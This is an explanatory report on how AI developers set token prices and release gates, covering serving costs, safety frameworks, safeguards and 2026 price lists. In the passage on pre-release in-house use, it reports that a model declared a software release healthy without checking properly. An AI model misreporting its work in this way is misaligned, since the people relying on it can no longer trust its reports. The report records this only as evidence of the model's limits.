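# Pricing and release decisions for AI models: how developers set token prices and use safety evaluations to decide what ships

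## What developers decide when they put a model on sale

A company that sells access to an AI model has to decide what to charge for it, and whether, when and to whom to offer it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, announced its price and release decisions for a new model on a single page. Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever made generally available, went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The announcement also described the model's safeguards, including a mechanism that passes requests on certain dangerous subjects to a less capable model. Anthropic also introduced Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and offered it at the same price, but only to a small group of approved organisations.

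Anthropic's announcement only hints at how the people involved made trade-offs. The company wrote that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, so as to release the model "both safely and quickly". It staggered access for some customers because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. This is the company's own account of its motives, but outsiders can see that the price, the safeguards and the rules on who could buy arrived together, and that customers had to accept them as one offer.

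Launches like this raise questions that people often ask separately. What sets the price of a token? What sets the release gate, the condition that somebody must judge to be met before a given group of users gets access to a model? How do prices and release gates affect each other, given that safeguards cost money to run, low token prices also reduce attackers' costs, and a developer earns no customer revenue from a model it holds back? Should the company or a government decide? It helps to know first what is on sale and what normally happens to a model between training and retirement.

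### Tokens and how customers pay for them

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. Both figures are approximate because a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word is split, and two models may split the same passage into different numbers of tokens.

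Input tokens are what the customer sends, such as a question, instructions or a long contract to summarise. Output tokens are what the model generates, and the seller usually charges more for them. Many models also generate "reasoning" tokens to work through a problem before they answer. These tokens do not appear in the reply, but OpenAI bills them as output. At list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token request costs 2 cents and a 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents. If the model also generates 3,000 reasoning tokens billed as output, they add 15 cents, which is more than two thirds of the 22-cent total.

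The list price is a poor guide to what a piece of work will cost, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. OpenAI therefore advises customers to test representative tasks and compare the totals. The total also depends on cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed and stored. The provider charges a lower rate when the customer sends this text again. Software Mansion, a software firm, calculates the full bill in its guide *Model pricing* by adding the charges for input, output, writing to the cache and reading from it.

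Customers reach a model mainly through an application programming interface (API) or a subscription. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and the customer pays by the token. A subscription gives a person the developer's app for a flat monthly fee, with limits on use. Heavier API use brings the developer more revenue, but a heavy subscriber pays the same fee as a light one while using more computing capacity. Accordingly, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave API customers full access from the first day and gave subscribers full access at no extra charge for two weeks. After that, it planned to make subscribers buy usage credits until it had enough capacity to return the model to the standard plans.

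The route also affects what happens when a safeguard flags a request. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes automatically to an older model and the user gets a notice. Over the API, the default is a refusal with a stated reason, and the customer's programmers have to set up or turn on the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's technical documentation for the launch.

### Hosted and open-weight models

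Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means that it runs on computers the developer or a business partner controls. Customers send text and get text back, but they never receive the model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, adjusted during training. Anthropic does not release these numbers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, also lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

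Companies can sell hosted models they did not make. For example, the cloud provider AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 to its customers on launch day. *Tokens and pricing*, from the payments company Stripe, distinguishes a model's "author" from its "provider", which serves the request and sets the rate. Prices for the same model can differ between providers.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer gives up most of its control over price, because rival hosts can offer the same model for less (if the licence allows it) and users with the right machines pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. It also cannot withdraw the model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it, which was possible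 because every request passed through servers that it or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make users run the monitoring and filtering that surround a hosted model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights, where a determined user can try to train it away.

### From training to retirement

The process usually starts with training. Anthropic trained its new model on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests several of them well before the product is finished.

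A developer's staff normally work with a model before outsiders can buy it, and what they notice becomes part of the evidence about it. Anthropic reported that it used Mythos 5 extensively in-house before release. It described examples of poor work, including one in which the model declared a software release healthy without checking properly. The company relied partly on such cases when it concluded that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. This kind of evidence is more realistic than formal tests, but it comes from people with a stake in the product, and outsiders see only the examples that the company selects.

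The formal tests look for particular dangerous abilities, to help developers judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy describes this threshold in words, and no single test score corresponds to it. Anthropic (2026) found it difficult to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5 had reached the threshold, so it treated the model as though it had and applied the matching protections.

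Developers set thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It contains a release gate, a commitment not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and developers can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. Frameworks have since acquired some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts them among the foundations of newer laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second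 document to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its basis.

If the tests turn up something worrying, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures to reduce misuse or harmful behaviour by the model. Some safeguards are administrative. For models at the level of Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that it keep all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests. Other safeguards are software, such as classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Fable 5 has a cybersecurity classifier that looks for requests to break into computer systems. When it detects one in the app, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This is called fallback. In Anthropic's early data,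 more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but this is a poor measure of how often it affected legitimate security researchers, since most sessions have nothing to do with security.

The developer usually reports all this testing in a system card, which it publishes with the model. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is over 300 pages long and covers topics including weapons-related knowledge, hacking, deceptive behaviour and performance on ordinary work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside organisations for some of them. It revised the card two days after the launch because it had changed how one of the safeguards worked.

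The developer may then release the model in steps. In a restricted release, it offers a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, which went to a limited set of companies and other bodies that defend important software. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. A general release, open to any paying customer or member of the public, followed in June with Fable 5. The steps can overlap, as they did when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a restricted group on the same day as Fable 5.

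After a launch, a developer can change the model's list price, alter what a subscription includes, or release a successor at a different price. Whether a successor's price counts as a rise or a cut depends on which earlier model it is compared with. The two June models cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, but twice as much as the standard version of Opus 4.8, which until then had been the best Claude model ordinary customers could buy.

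The developer's last step is to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four states. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works but has a recommended replacement and, usually, a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for models it has released publicly. It gave the minimum for Claude Opus 4.5, notifying customers on 23 November 2026 that the model would be retired on 22 January 2027. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so it may retire a model that people are still willing to pay for. It acknowledges that customers have to move their software, researchers lose the chance to make comparisons, and retirement carries some safety risks. The company has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models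 publicly available again at some point.

### Who handles price and who handles safety

Developers publish a good deal about how they clear a model for release and very little about how they price it, though their job advertisements give some details. OpenAI has a Pricing & Monetization team that works with product, engineering, data science, finance and sales staff. According to OpenAI's *Pricing Strategist, API*, which is listed under the finance department, the person hired will recommend prices for new models and develop the rules on discounts. OpenAI's *Founding Data Scientist, Pricing & Monetization* places the work close to the chief financial officer and a Head of Pricing. At Anthropic, finance analysts estimate what tasks cost on differently priced products and how strongly customers react to price, and they run analyses around every launch, according to a July advertisement (Anthropic,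 2026). Anthropic also gave a product manager for Claude Code, its programming tool, responsibility for "pricing, packaging, and enterprise go-to-market strategy". These advertisements describe the work a company wants done, which may differ from how it makes decisions in practice, and none of them identifies who gives final approval to a launch price.

At Anthropic, specialists run the safety evaluations and write up their findings, colleagues criticise them, and the material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's framework. This officer and the chief executive make the final determination on the periodic reports that assess the risk of all the company's models together, and decide on any deployment plans that depend on that determination. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's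 governance. Anthropic requires explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

OpenAI divides the work differently. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated its framework. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In both companies, specialists advise on safety, and senior executives who are also responsible for revenue decide.

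## What it costs to produce a token

Customers of hosted models mostly pay by the token, but the seller pays for its computers by the hour. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens those computers can produce in an hour, which varies greatly with the design of the model, the length of the text, the speed customers expect and the number of people using the computers at once.

### How a server handles a request

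Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. A model's weights are stored in the GPU's memory, and the GPU has to move them to its arithmetic circuits each time it uses them. If a model is too big for one GPU, engineers split it across several, which have to exchange intermediate results.

The server first processes the prompt, in a step called prefill. It has all the input tokens from the start, so it can process them in parallel. Once a GPU has fetched some of the weights, it can apply them to thousands of tokens before fetching more. The server also stores some intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, because it will need them later.

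The model then starts decoding, which means writing the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPUs must read the weights again, along with the KV cache for the whole conversation so far. This reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gives the specifications of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. On those figures, two H100s would need about 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters, but less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token.

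A server with a single customer would therefore leave its arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time. Engineers avoid this by batching, which means generating the next token for many customers together, so that one reading of the weights produces many tokens. In Erdil's simplest model, the time for each step is whichever of these is longer:

- **Reading time** = bytes per parameter × number of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
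- **Arithmetic time** = 2 × number of parameters × requests in the batch ÷ operations per second

On an H100 with two bytes per parameter, reading the model's weights from memory takes as long as the arithmetic when about 300 requests are batched together. Adding a request to a smaller batch costs almost nothing. Adding one to a larger batch slows down every request and doesn't make the tokens any cheaper.

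Batching helps less when the text is long, because requests share the model's weights but each has a separate KV cache. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SnowballCost*, using four GPUs and a small open-weight model of about 7 billion parameters. With responses of about 2,000 tokens, the GPUs produced 175 tokens a second for one request and 7,380 for 64 simultaneous requests, a 42-fold gain. With responses of about 32,000 tokens, the gain was 22.5-fold.

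### Why output costs more than input, and reused input costs less

Prefill uses a GPU much more efficiently than decoding, which is the main technical reason sellers charge less for input. Erdil estimates that processing a million tokens with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, would cost about $0.11 if the GPUs always did arithmetic at full capacity. At practical speeds, decoding uses only about a sixth of this capacity, so a million output tokens cost about $0.70. Erdil expects prefill to use at least half the capacity, so input should cost about a third as much as output. He found about the same ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

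Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Fable 5. This is consistent with Erdil's estimate of a three- to fivefold gap in GPU use for short texts. But a seller can also choose the price ratio for commercial reasons, so list prices alone don't reveal the ratio of costs.

Reused input is cheaper because the server can skip most of the prefill. Suppose a customer asks several questions about the same 100,000-token document, using a model with 123 billion parameters (the size of Mistral Large 2, another of Erdil's examples). Processing the document would take about 50 seconds on one H100, not counting the work of relating its tokens to one another. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the first question, it doesn't have to repeat this work for the second.

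Keeping the cache takes up memory that could otherwise hold other customers' conversations. Mistral Large 2 needs about 360 kilobytes for each token, so the document would take up 36 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of an H100. The provider can move the cache to cheaper storage, but must then load it back before answering. Either way, it has to read the cache during decoding. It therefore makes sense for providers to discount cached input but still charge for it.

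### From machine time to cost per million tokens

The basic formula is:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000**

If eight GPUs cost $2 an hour each, running all of them costs $16 an hour. If together they produce 2,000 tokens a second, they produce 7.2 million an hour, and a million tokens cost about $2.22. If the rate falls to 1,000 tokens a second, the GPUs still cost $16 an hour, so the cost of a million tokens doubles to about $4.44.

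Feng and colleagues use the same relation, with costs and tokens measured per second. Based on their measurements, if each of their four GPUs cost $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $12.70 with one request at a time and about $0.30 with 64 batched together (for the shorter responses). A new seller with few customers could therefore have much higher costs than an established rival, even if it ran the same model on the same chips.

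### The trade between speed and cost

A seller can fill its batches to make tokens cheaply, or it can run smaller batches and spread the model over more GPUs so that each customer gets an answer sooner. Erdil modeled this choice, assuming H100s at $2 an hour that reach 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of their memory bandwidth, with enough demand to fill the batches.

Adding GPUs speeds up decoding because each GPU then has fewer weights to read. However, the GPUs have to exchange results about four times in each of the model's layers, and each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds. In a model with 80 layers, that adds up to more than 2 milliseconds per token, however fast the chips are. The exchanges also take longer as the number of GPUs grows, so beyond some point adding more slows decoding.

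How far a seller should go depends on what customers will pay for speed. Erdil could match the speeds and prices on the market in 2024 by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that customers would pay about eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. (Some of his calculations use the fourth power.) His model then gives these setups for three open-weight models:

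| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens | GPUs | Requests in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

The fastest possible setup for Llama 3.1 405B would give a user 122 tokens a second, twice the speed in the table, but it would need 48 GPUs and would serve one request at a time.

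These results also depend on engineering techniques that improve the trade-off between speed and cost. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil assumed that the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%. For Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights, this doubled the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raised the cost only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, so there is less data to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the estimated cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 and made it faster, though a seller has to check that the model's answers don't get worse.

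The cost of a token also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*), which cuts the arithmetic per token about 18-fold. Outsiders who estimate the serving cost of a closed model such as Fable 5 have to guess at these details.

Erdil compared an early, simplified version of his model with market prices and estimated that hosts charged less than twice what they paid to rent GPUs. The estimate, published in 2025, used prices from April 2024 and covered only two Llama models. Both are open-weight, so competition among hosts probably kept the markup low. The developer of a closed model has more room to charge above cost.

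### When a long response loses money

Most sellers charge a fixed rate per output token, but later tokens in an answer cost more to produce than earlier ones. The KV cache grows with every token, and the GPUs have to read all of it to produce the next one. Erdil calculates that when a conversation already contains 100,000 tokens, reading the cache of Mistral Large 2 costs about $6.06 per million output tokens, before any other expense. DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth of the size per token, so it avoids most of this cost.

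Feng and colleagues studied when such costs exceed revenue. Their break-even condition is:

**Price per token × tokens produced per second ≥ cost of the machines per second**

They found that decoding a single response of L tokens takes time cL + dL². The first term covers reading the weights and other fixed work for each token, and the second covers the growing cache. For the 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, c was 5.7 milliseconds and d was 5.65 billionths of a second. Revenue rises in proportion to L, while the cost has a squared term, so a long enough response always loses money.

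For example, suppose that each GPU costs $2 an hour and the seller charges $15 per million output tokens. (Both numbers are made up.) If a response runs alone, each token after about the 93,000th would cost more than it earns, and the response as a whole would lose money after about 186,000 tokens. Batching raises both limits but can't remove them, because the server has to read each customer's cache separately.

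The researchers also sent 1,000 requests at once to a machine with eight GPUs, forcing 11 of them to generate very long responses. The machine produced about 3,700 tokens a second for the 105 seconds it took to serve the ordinary requests, then spent about three hours finishing the 11 long responses at about 130 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for each GPU, this slowdown would raise the break-even price from about $1.20 to about $34 per million tokens. The ordinary customers hardly noticed, so a seller that monitored only their waiting times would miss the higher cost.

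The problem probably arises less often in practice than in this experiment. The researchers sent no new requests after the initial burst, whereas a busy service would keep filling the batch. Responses this long are also rare; in the chat datasets the researchers examined, 99% were under 4,000 tokens. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the growing cache accounts for about 0.5% of decoding time at 5,000 tokens and 12% at 131,000, which is close to the 128,000-token limit of several leading models. A flat price is therefore a reasonable approximation for most current use, but it will become less accurate if developers raise the limits and customers have models work for longer without stopping.

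### Training, research and idle machines

So far the calculation covers only serving the model. Du puts the cost of training it at between $1 million and $400 million. This is a sunk cost, meaning the developer spends the money before selling any tokens and can't get it back by serving fewer customers. A training cost of $340 million, the figure Du uses for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, would add $34 to the cost of each million tokens if the model produced 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime, but only 34 cents if it produced a quadrillion.

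Once a model is trained, the developer gains from any sale above the cost of serving it, even if the price doesn't cover a full share of the training cost. In the long run, somebody has to pay for training and for the research behind the next model, including failed experiments. Du found that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a price about 0.43% higher. This is weak evidence that developers pass on part of the cost, because the sample is small, the result is borderline statistically significant, and models that are expensive to train are often also expensive to serve.

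The formula should count every hour the seller pays for, including idle hours, which are easy to overlook. If the eight GPUs in the earlier example produce 2,000 tokens a second for half the day and nothing for the other half, the average cost is $4.44 per million tokens, the same as if they ran at half speed all day. A seller needs some spare capacity for busy periods, and engineers can use part of it for research or for work that customers don't need immediately.

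The seller can reduce the hourly cost by committing to machines for years, but it then has to pay for them even if demand falls. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which cost "significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments", according to its amended securities filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. However, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's long-term contracts could reduce its margins if demand slows while its customers remain free to leave.

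### Margins in the 2026 filings

The cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing a service, and the gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying it. For an AI developer, the cost of revenue is likely to be mostly computing. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than a securities filing, and the *Financial Times* verified them. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

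Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to list the company's shares on the stock market, made its costs public. A week later the company added third-quarter results. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, on revenue of $16.956 billion. That is 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from about 48 cents in the second quarter. Sacra warns that this expense includes more than serving customers, so the ratio "does not establish a gross margin". But if the expense covers all of Anthropic's computing, serving customers cost at most 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

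*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, an article by Palazzolo published after the original filing, has a much more favourable figure in its headline. An 85% margin leaves only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue for costs, but compute and infrastructure took about 55 cents in the first half of 2026, the period the filing covers. The 85% figure must therefore exclude most of the company's computing costs, presumably including training and research.

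If the 85% measures revenue against the cost of serving customers, Anthropic's revenue is between six and seven times its serving costs. The hosts in Erdil's comparison charged less than twice the cost of renting their GPUs. The two figures come from different years and count different costs, but a gap this large would mean that serving costs explain only a small part of what Anthropic charges.

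## How developers set and change token prices

Serving costs may explain only a small part of what Anthropic charges. Developers don't publish how they choose their prices, but they do publish detailed price lists. Some charges on these lists vary with the cost of the work, others separate customers who will pay more from those who won't, and several do both.

### List prices in 2026

The table gives prices per million tokens, each with a date on which it applied. The Mythos Preview price comes from Cabili (2026), *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*, and the current Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI, and the GPT-6.2 prices come from Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The Kimi K3 price comes from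 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, developed Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | $10 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 17 July | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9 September | $10 | $50 |
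| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 27 September | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 27 September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 30 November | $3 | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 30 November | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1 December | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 December | $8 | $40 |
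| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1 December | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1 December | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | 1 December | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Every model in the table charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Among older models, the ratio is six for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight for OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Output costs more to produce, but how much more depends on a model's design and the length of its conversations, so the ratio of production costs is unlikely to be five for all of the models in the table. The sellers seem to have settled on a round number that is about right.

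OpenAI and Anthropic also charge identical prices at three levels. Fable 5.2 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, and Haiku 5.5 (for shorter prompts) the same as GPT-6 Luna. The prices of their top models fell together, from $10 and $50 in September to $8 and $40 in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, as Willison noted. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have the same costs at all three levels, so each probably looks at what the other charges.

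A company's models differ in price partly because smaller models need less computing. A wide price range also lets the company sell to people with very different budgets without cutting the price of its best model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, costs 80 times as much per token as its Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with Opus 5.5, at half the price of Fable 5.2, for most everyday work.

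OpenAI charges more for some models that only approved customers can use. GPT-5.6 Cyber, for security work, costs $12.50 and $75, compared with $4 and $20 for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for the life sciences, costs $15 and $75, which is 50% more than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's price list for large businesses. Anthropic, by contrast, sells Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2. OpenAI could charge a premium even if its restricted models cost no more to run, because only approved customers can buy them and few rivals sell anything similar.

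### How prices change

Developers usually change prices by launching a new model. For example, the price of Anthropic's restricted models fell by 60% in two months when Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview. Developers can also use promotions. Google Cloud listed Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $4 and $20 but gave customers back half of their spending as credits, which reduced the prices to $2 and $10. The credits were due to end on 1 December, which would double what customers paid without changing the list price. OpenAI also called its lower price for GPT-5.6 Sol promotional, and promised it until at least 21 November.

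A promotion lets a seller test a lower price without committing to it. It may also limit the discounts the seller owes under its contracts. Anthropic states in its rate card that a promotional price "is not a list price" and does not modify the list prices. A customer whose contract sets a discount from the list price would therefore not automatically get that discount on top of the promotion.

Large customers often pay less than list price. Anthropic negotiates private discounts, and Google offers discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. These deals are mostly confidential, so outsiders usually have to compare list prices, which reflect what small customers pay.

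### Charges for stored text, long prompts, speed and location

The headline prices cover only new input and ordinary output. When a customer asks for text to be stored, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models. Five-minute storage therefore pays for itself the first time the customer reuses the text, and one-hour storage the second time. The higher charge for an hour is consistent with higher costs, since longer storage ties up memory for longer.

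However, the discounts have changed faster than the likely costs. Anthropic now charges a twentieth of the input price for reading stored text on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Google charge a twentieth on their newest models. On GPT-6.2, OpenAI offers storage for 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price and for 12 hours at 2.5 times, according to its price list. Google plans to start charging for storage on some Gemini 4 models in January 2027. Better engineering may have made stored text cheaper to handle, but the sellers are also competing for customers who run agents, models that work through a task in many steps and reread their stored history at each one.

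Long prompts cost more on some models. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes a surcharge on prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which are charged at twice the normal rate for all the input and 1.5 times the normal rate for the output. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, while one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Anthropic charges a single rate for prompts of up to a million tokens on most of its recent models, but on Haiku 5.5 every rate goes up fivefold above 100,000 tokens. The cost of processing a prompt rises gradually with its length and doesn't jump at a threshold. OpenAI also waives the surcharge for customers who use Codex, its programming tool, through a ChatGPT account. The computing is presumably the same, so the reason for the waiver must be commercial.

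Developers usually don't charge extra for long answers. Google lets Gemini 4 write up to a million tokens in one response and charges the same rate for every token. Going by measurements that Feng and colleagues made with a small model, reading the growing cache would take about half the total writing time for a response that long. Google instead protects itself by charging for any retrievable tokens when a response longer than 32,000 tokens fails because of a timeout. It has done this since 13 November, though it normally charges nothing for a failed request.

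Customers can also pay extra for speed or get a discount for accepting delay. All three companies take 50% off batch work, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. This work costs less to serve because the companies can run it when their machines would otherwise be idle. The discount also attracts customers who would not pay full price, while those who need an immediate answer can't use it.

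Developers also charge more for faster output. Anthropic charges double for a "fast mode" that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI charges double for its own fast mode and offers a still faster one, Ultrafast, which will cost GPT-6.2 customers three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. The initial rate looks like an introductory offer, since the product stays the same when the price doubles. Erdil's model of the 2024 market would suggest a larger surcharge than Anthropic's. If the value of a token rose with the cube of its speed, customers would pay nearly 16 times as much for tokens that came 2.5 times as fast. Either customers now care much less about speed, or Anthropic has chosen to charge less than they would pay.

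The fast version of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2 at normal speed, so customers can choose between a faster model and a more capable one without paying more.

Finally, all three companies charge about 10% more to customers who want their data processed in a particular region. This plausibly adds some cost, because the seller can't send requests to whichever machines are free. But many of these customers are bound by law or contract to control where their data goes, and a bank that must keep its data in the United States is unlikely to leave over 10%. The three companies have very different networks of data centres, so the matching percentage suggests that they set it by looking at each other.

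### One agent's bill

The price of stored, or cached, text matters so much because an agent's software sends the model the whole conversation again after each step, such as a search or a file edit, so that the model can decide what to do next. An agent that takes 200 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens of stored history will read 20 million cached tokens, even if it receives little new text.

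Suppose it also reads 2 million tokens of new input and writes 1 million tokens of output. Leaving out the charges for storing text, the bill on three successive versions of Fable is:

- **Fable 5:** $20 for new input, $20 for cached input at $1.00 per million, and $50 for output, making $90.
- **Fable 5.1:** $20 for new input, $5 for cached input at $0.25 per million, and $50 for output, making $75.
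- **Fable 5.2:** $16 for new input, $4 for cached input at $0.20 per million, and $40 for output, making $60.

Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5, so a customer who compared only those would have expected no saving. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported a 75% cut in the cost of reusing text, which takes a sixth off this bill. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, input and output prices fell by 20% and the bill fell by a third.

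GPT-6.2 Astra has the same headline price as Fable 5.2 but charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens, so the same tokens would cost $64. They would cost $32 on Opus 5.5 and, without caching, $216 on Fable 5.2. Setting up the cache badly can therefore cost far more than switching between the two leading models would save.

These sums assume that every model would use the same number of tokens, which is not what happens in practice.

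### Why list price and cost per task diverge

Artificial Analysis runs models through the Intelligence Index, a fixed collection of tests covering areas including programming, business tasks and factual knowledge, and calculates the average cost per task. Since June 2026 it has included cached input in the calculation, which brings the result closer to a real bill (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were unusually easy to compare in September because they had the same list price and, at their highest settings, the same score. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote about 78,000, which cost $1.35 and $3.90 at $50 per million. Most of the remaining cost must come from input. That remainder was higher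 for Fable 5.1, even though its cached text was priced at a quarter of Astra's, probably because Fable 5.1 took more steps. On one set of office tasks, Fable 5.1 took 60 turns per task and Astra took 24, and the model reads the history again on each turn.

More expensive tokens can also raise costs by less than their price suggests. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but its cost per task was only about 60% higher. In a separate set of programming tests, the cost was about 15% higher, because Astra used a third as many tokens. OpenAI made this its sales argument in *GPT‑6 Astra*, the announcement for business customers, which promises "fewer tokens with fewer retries" before mentioning the price per token.

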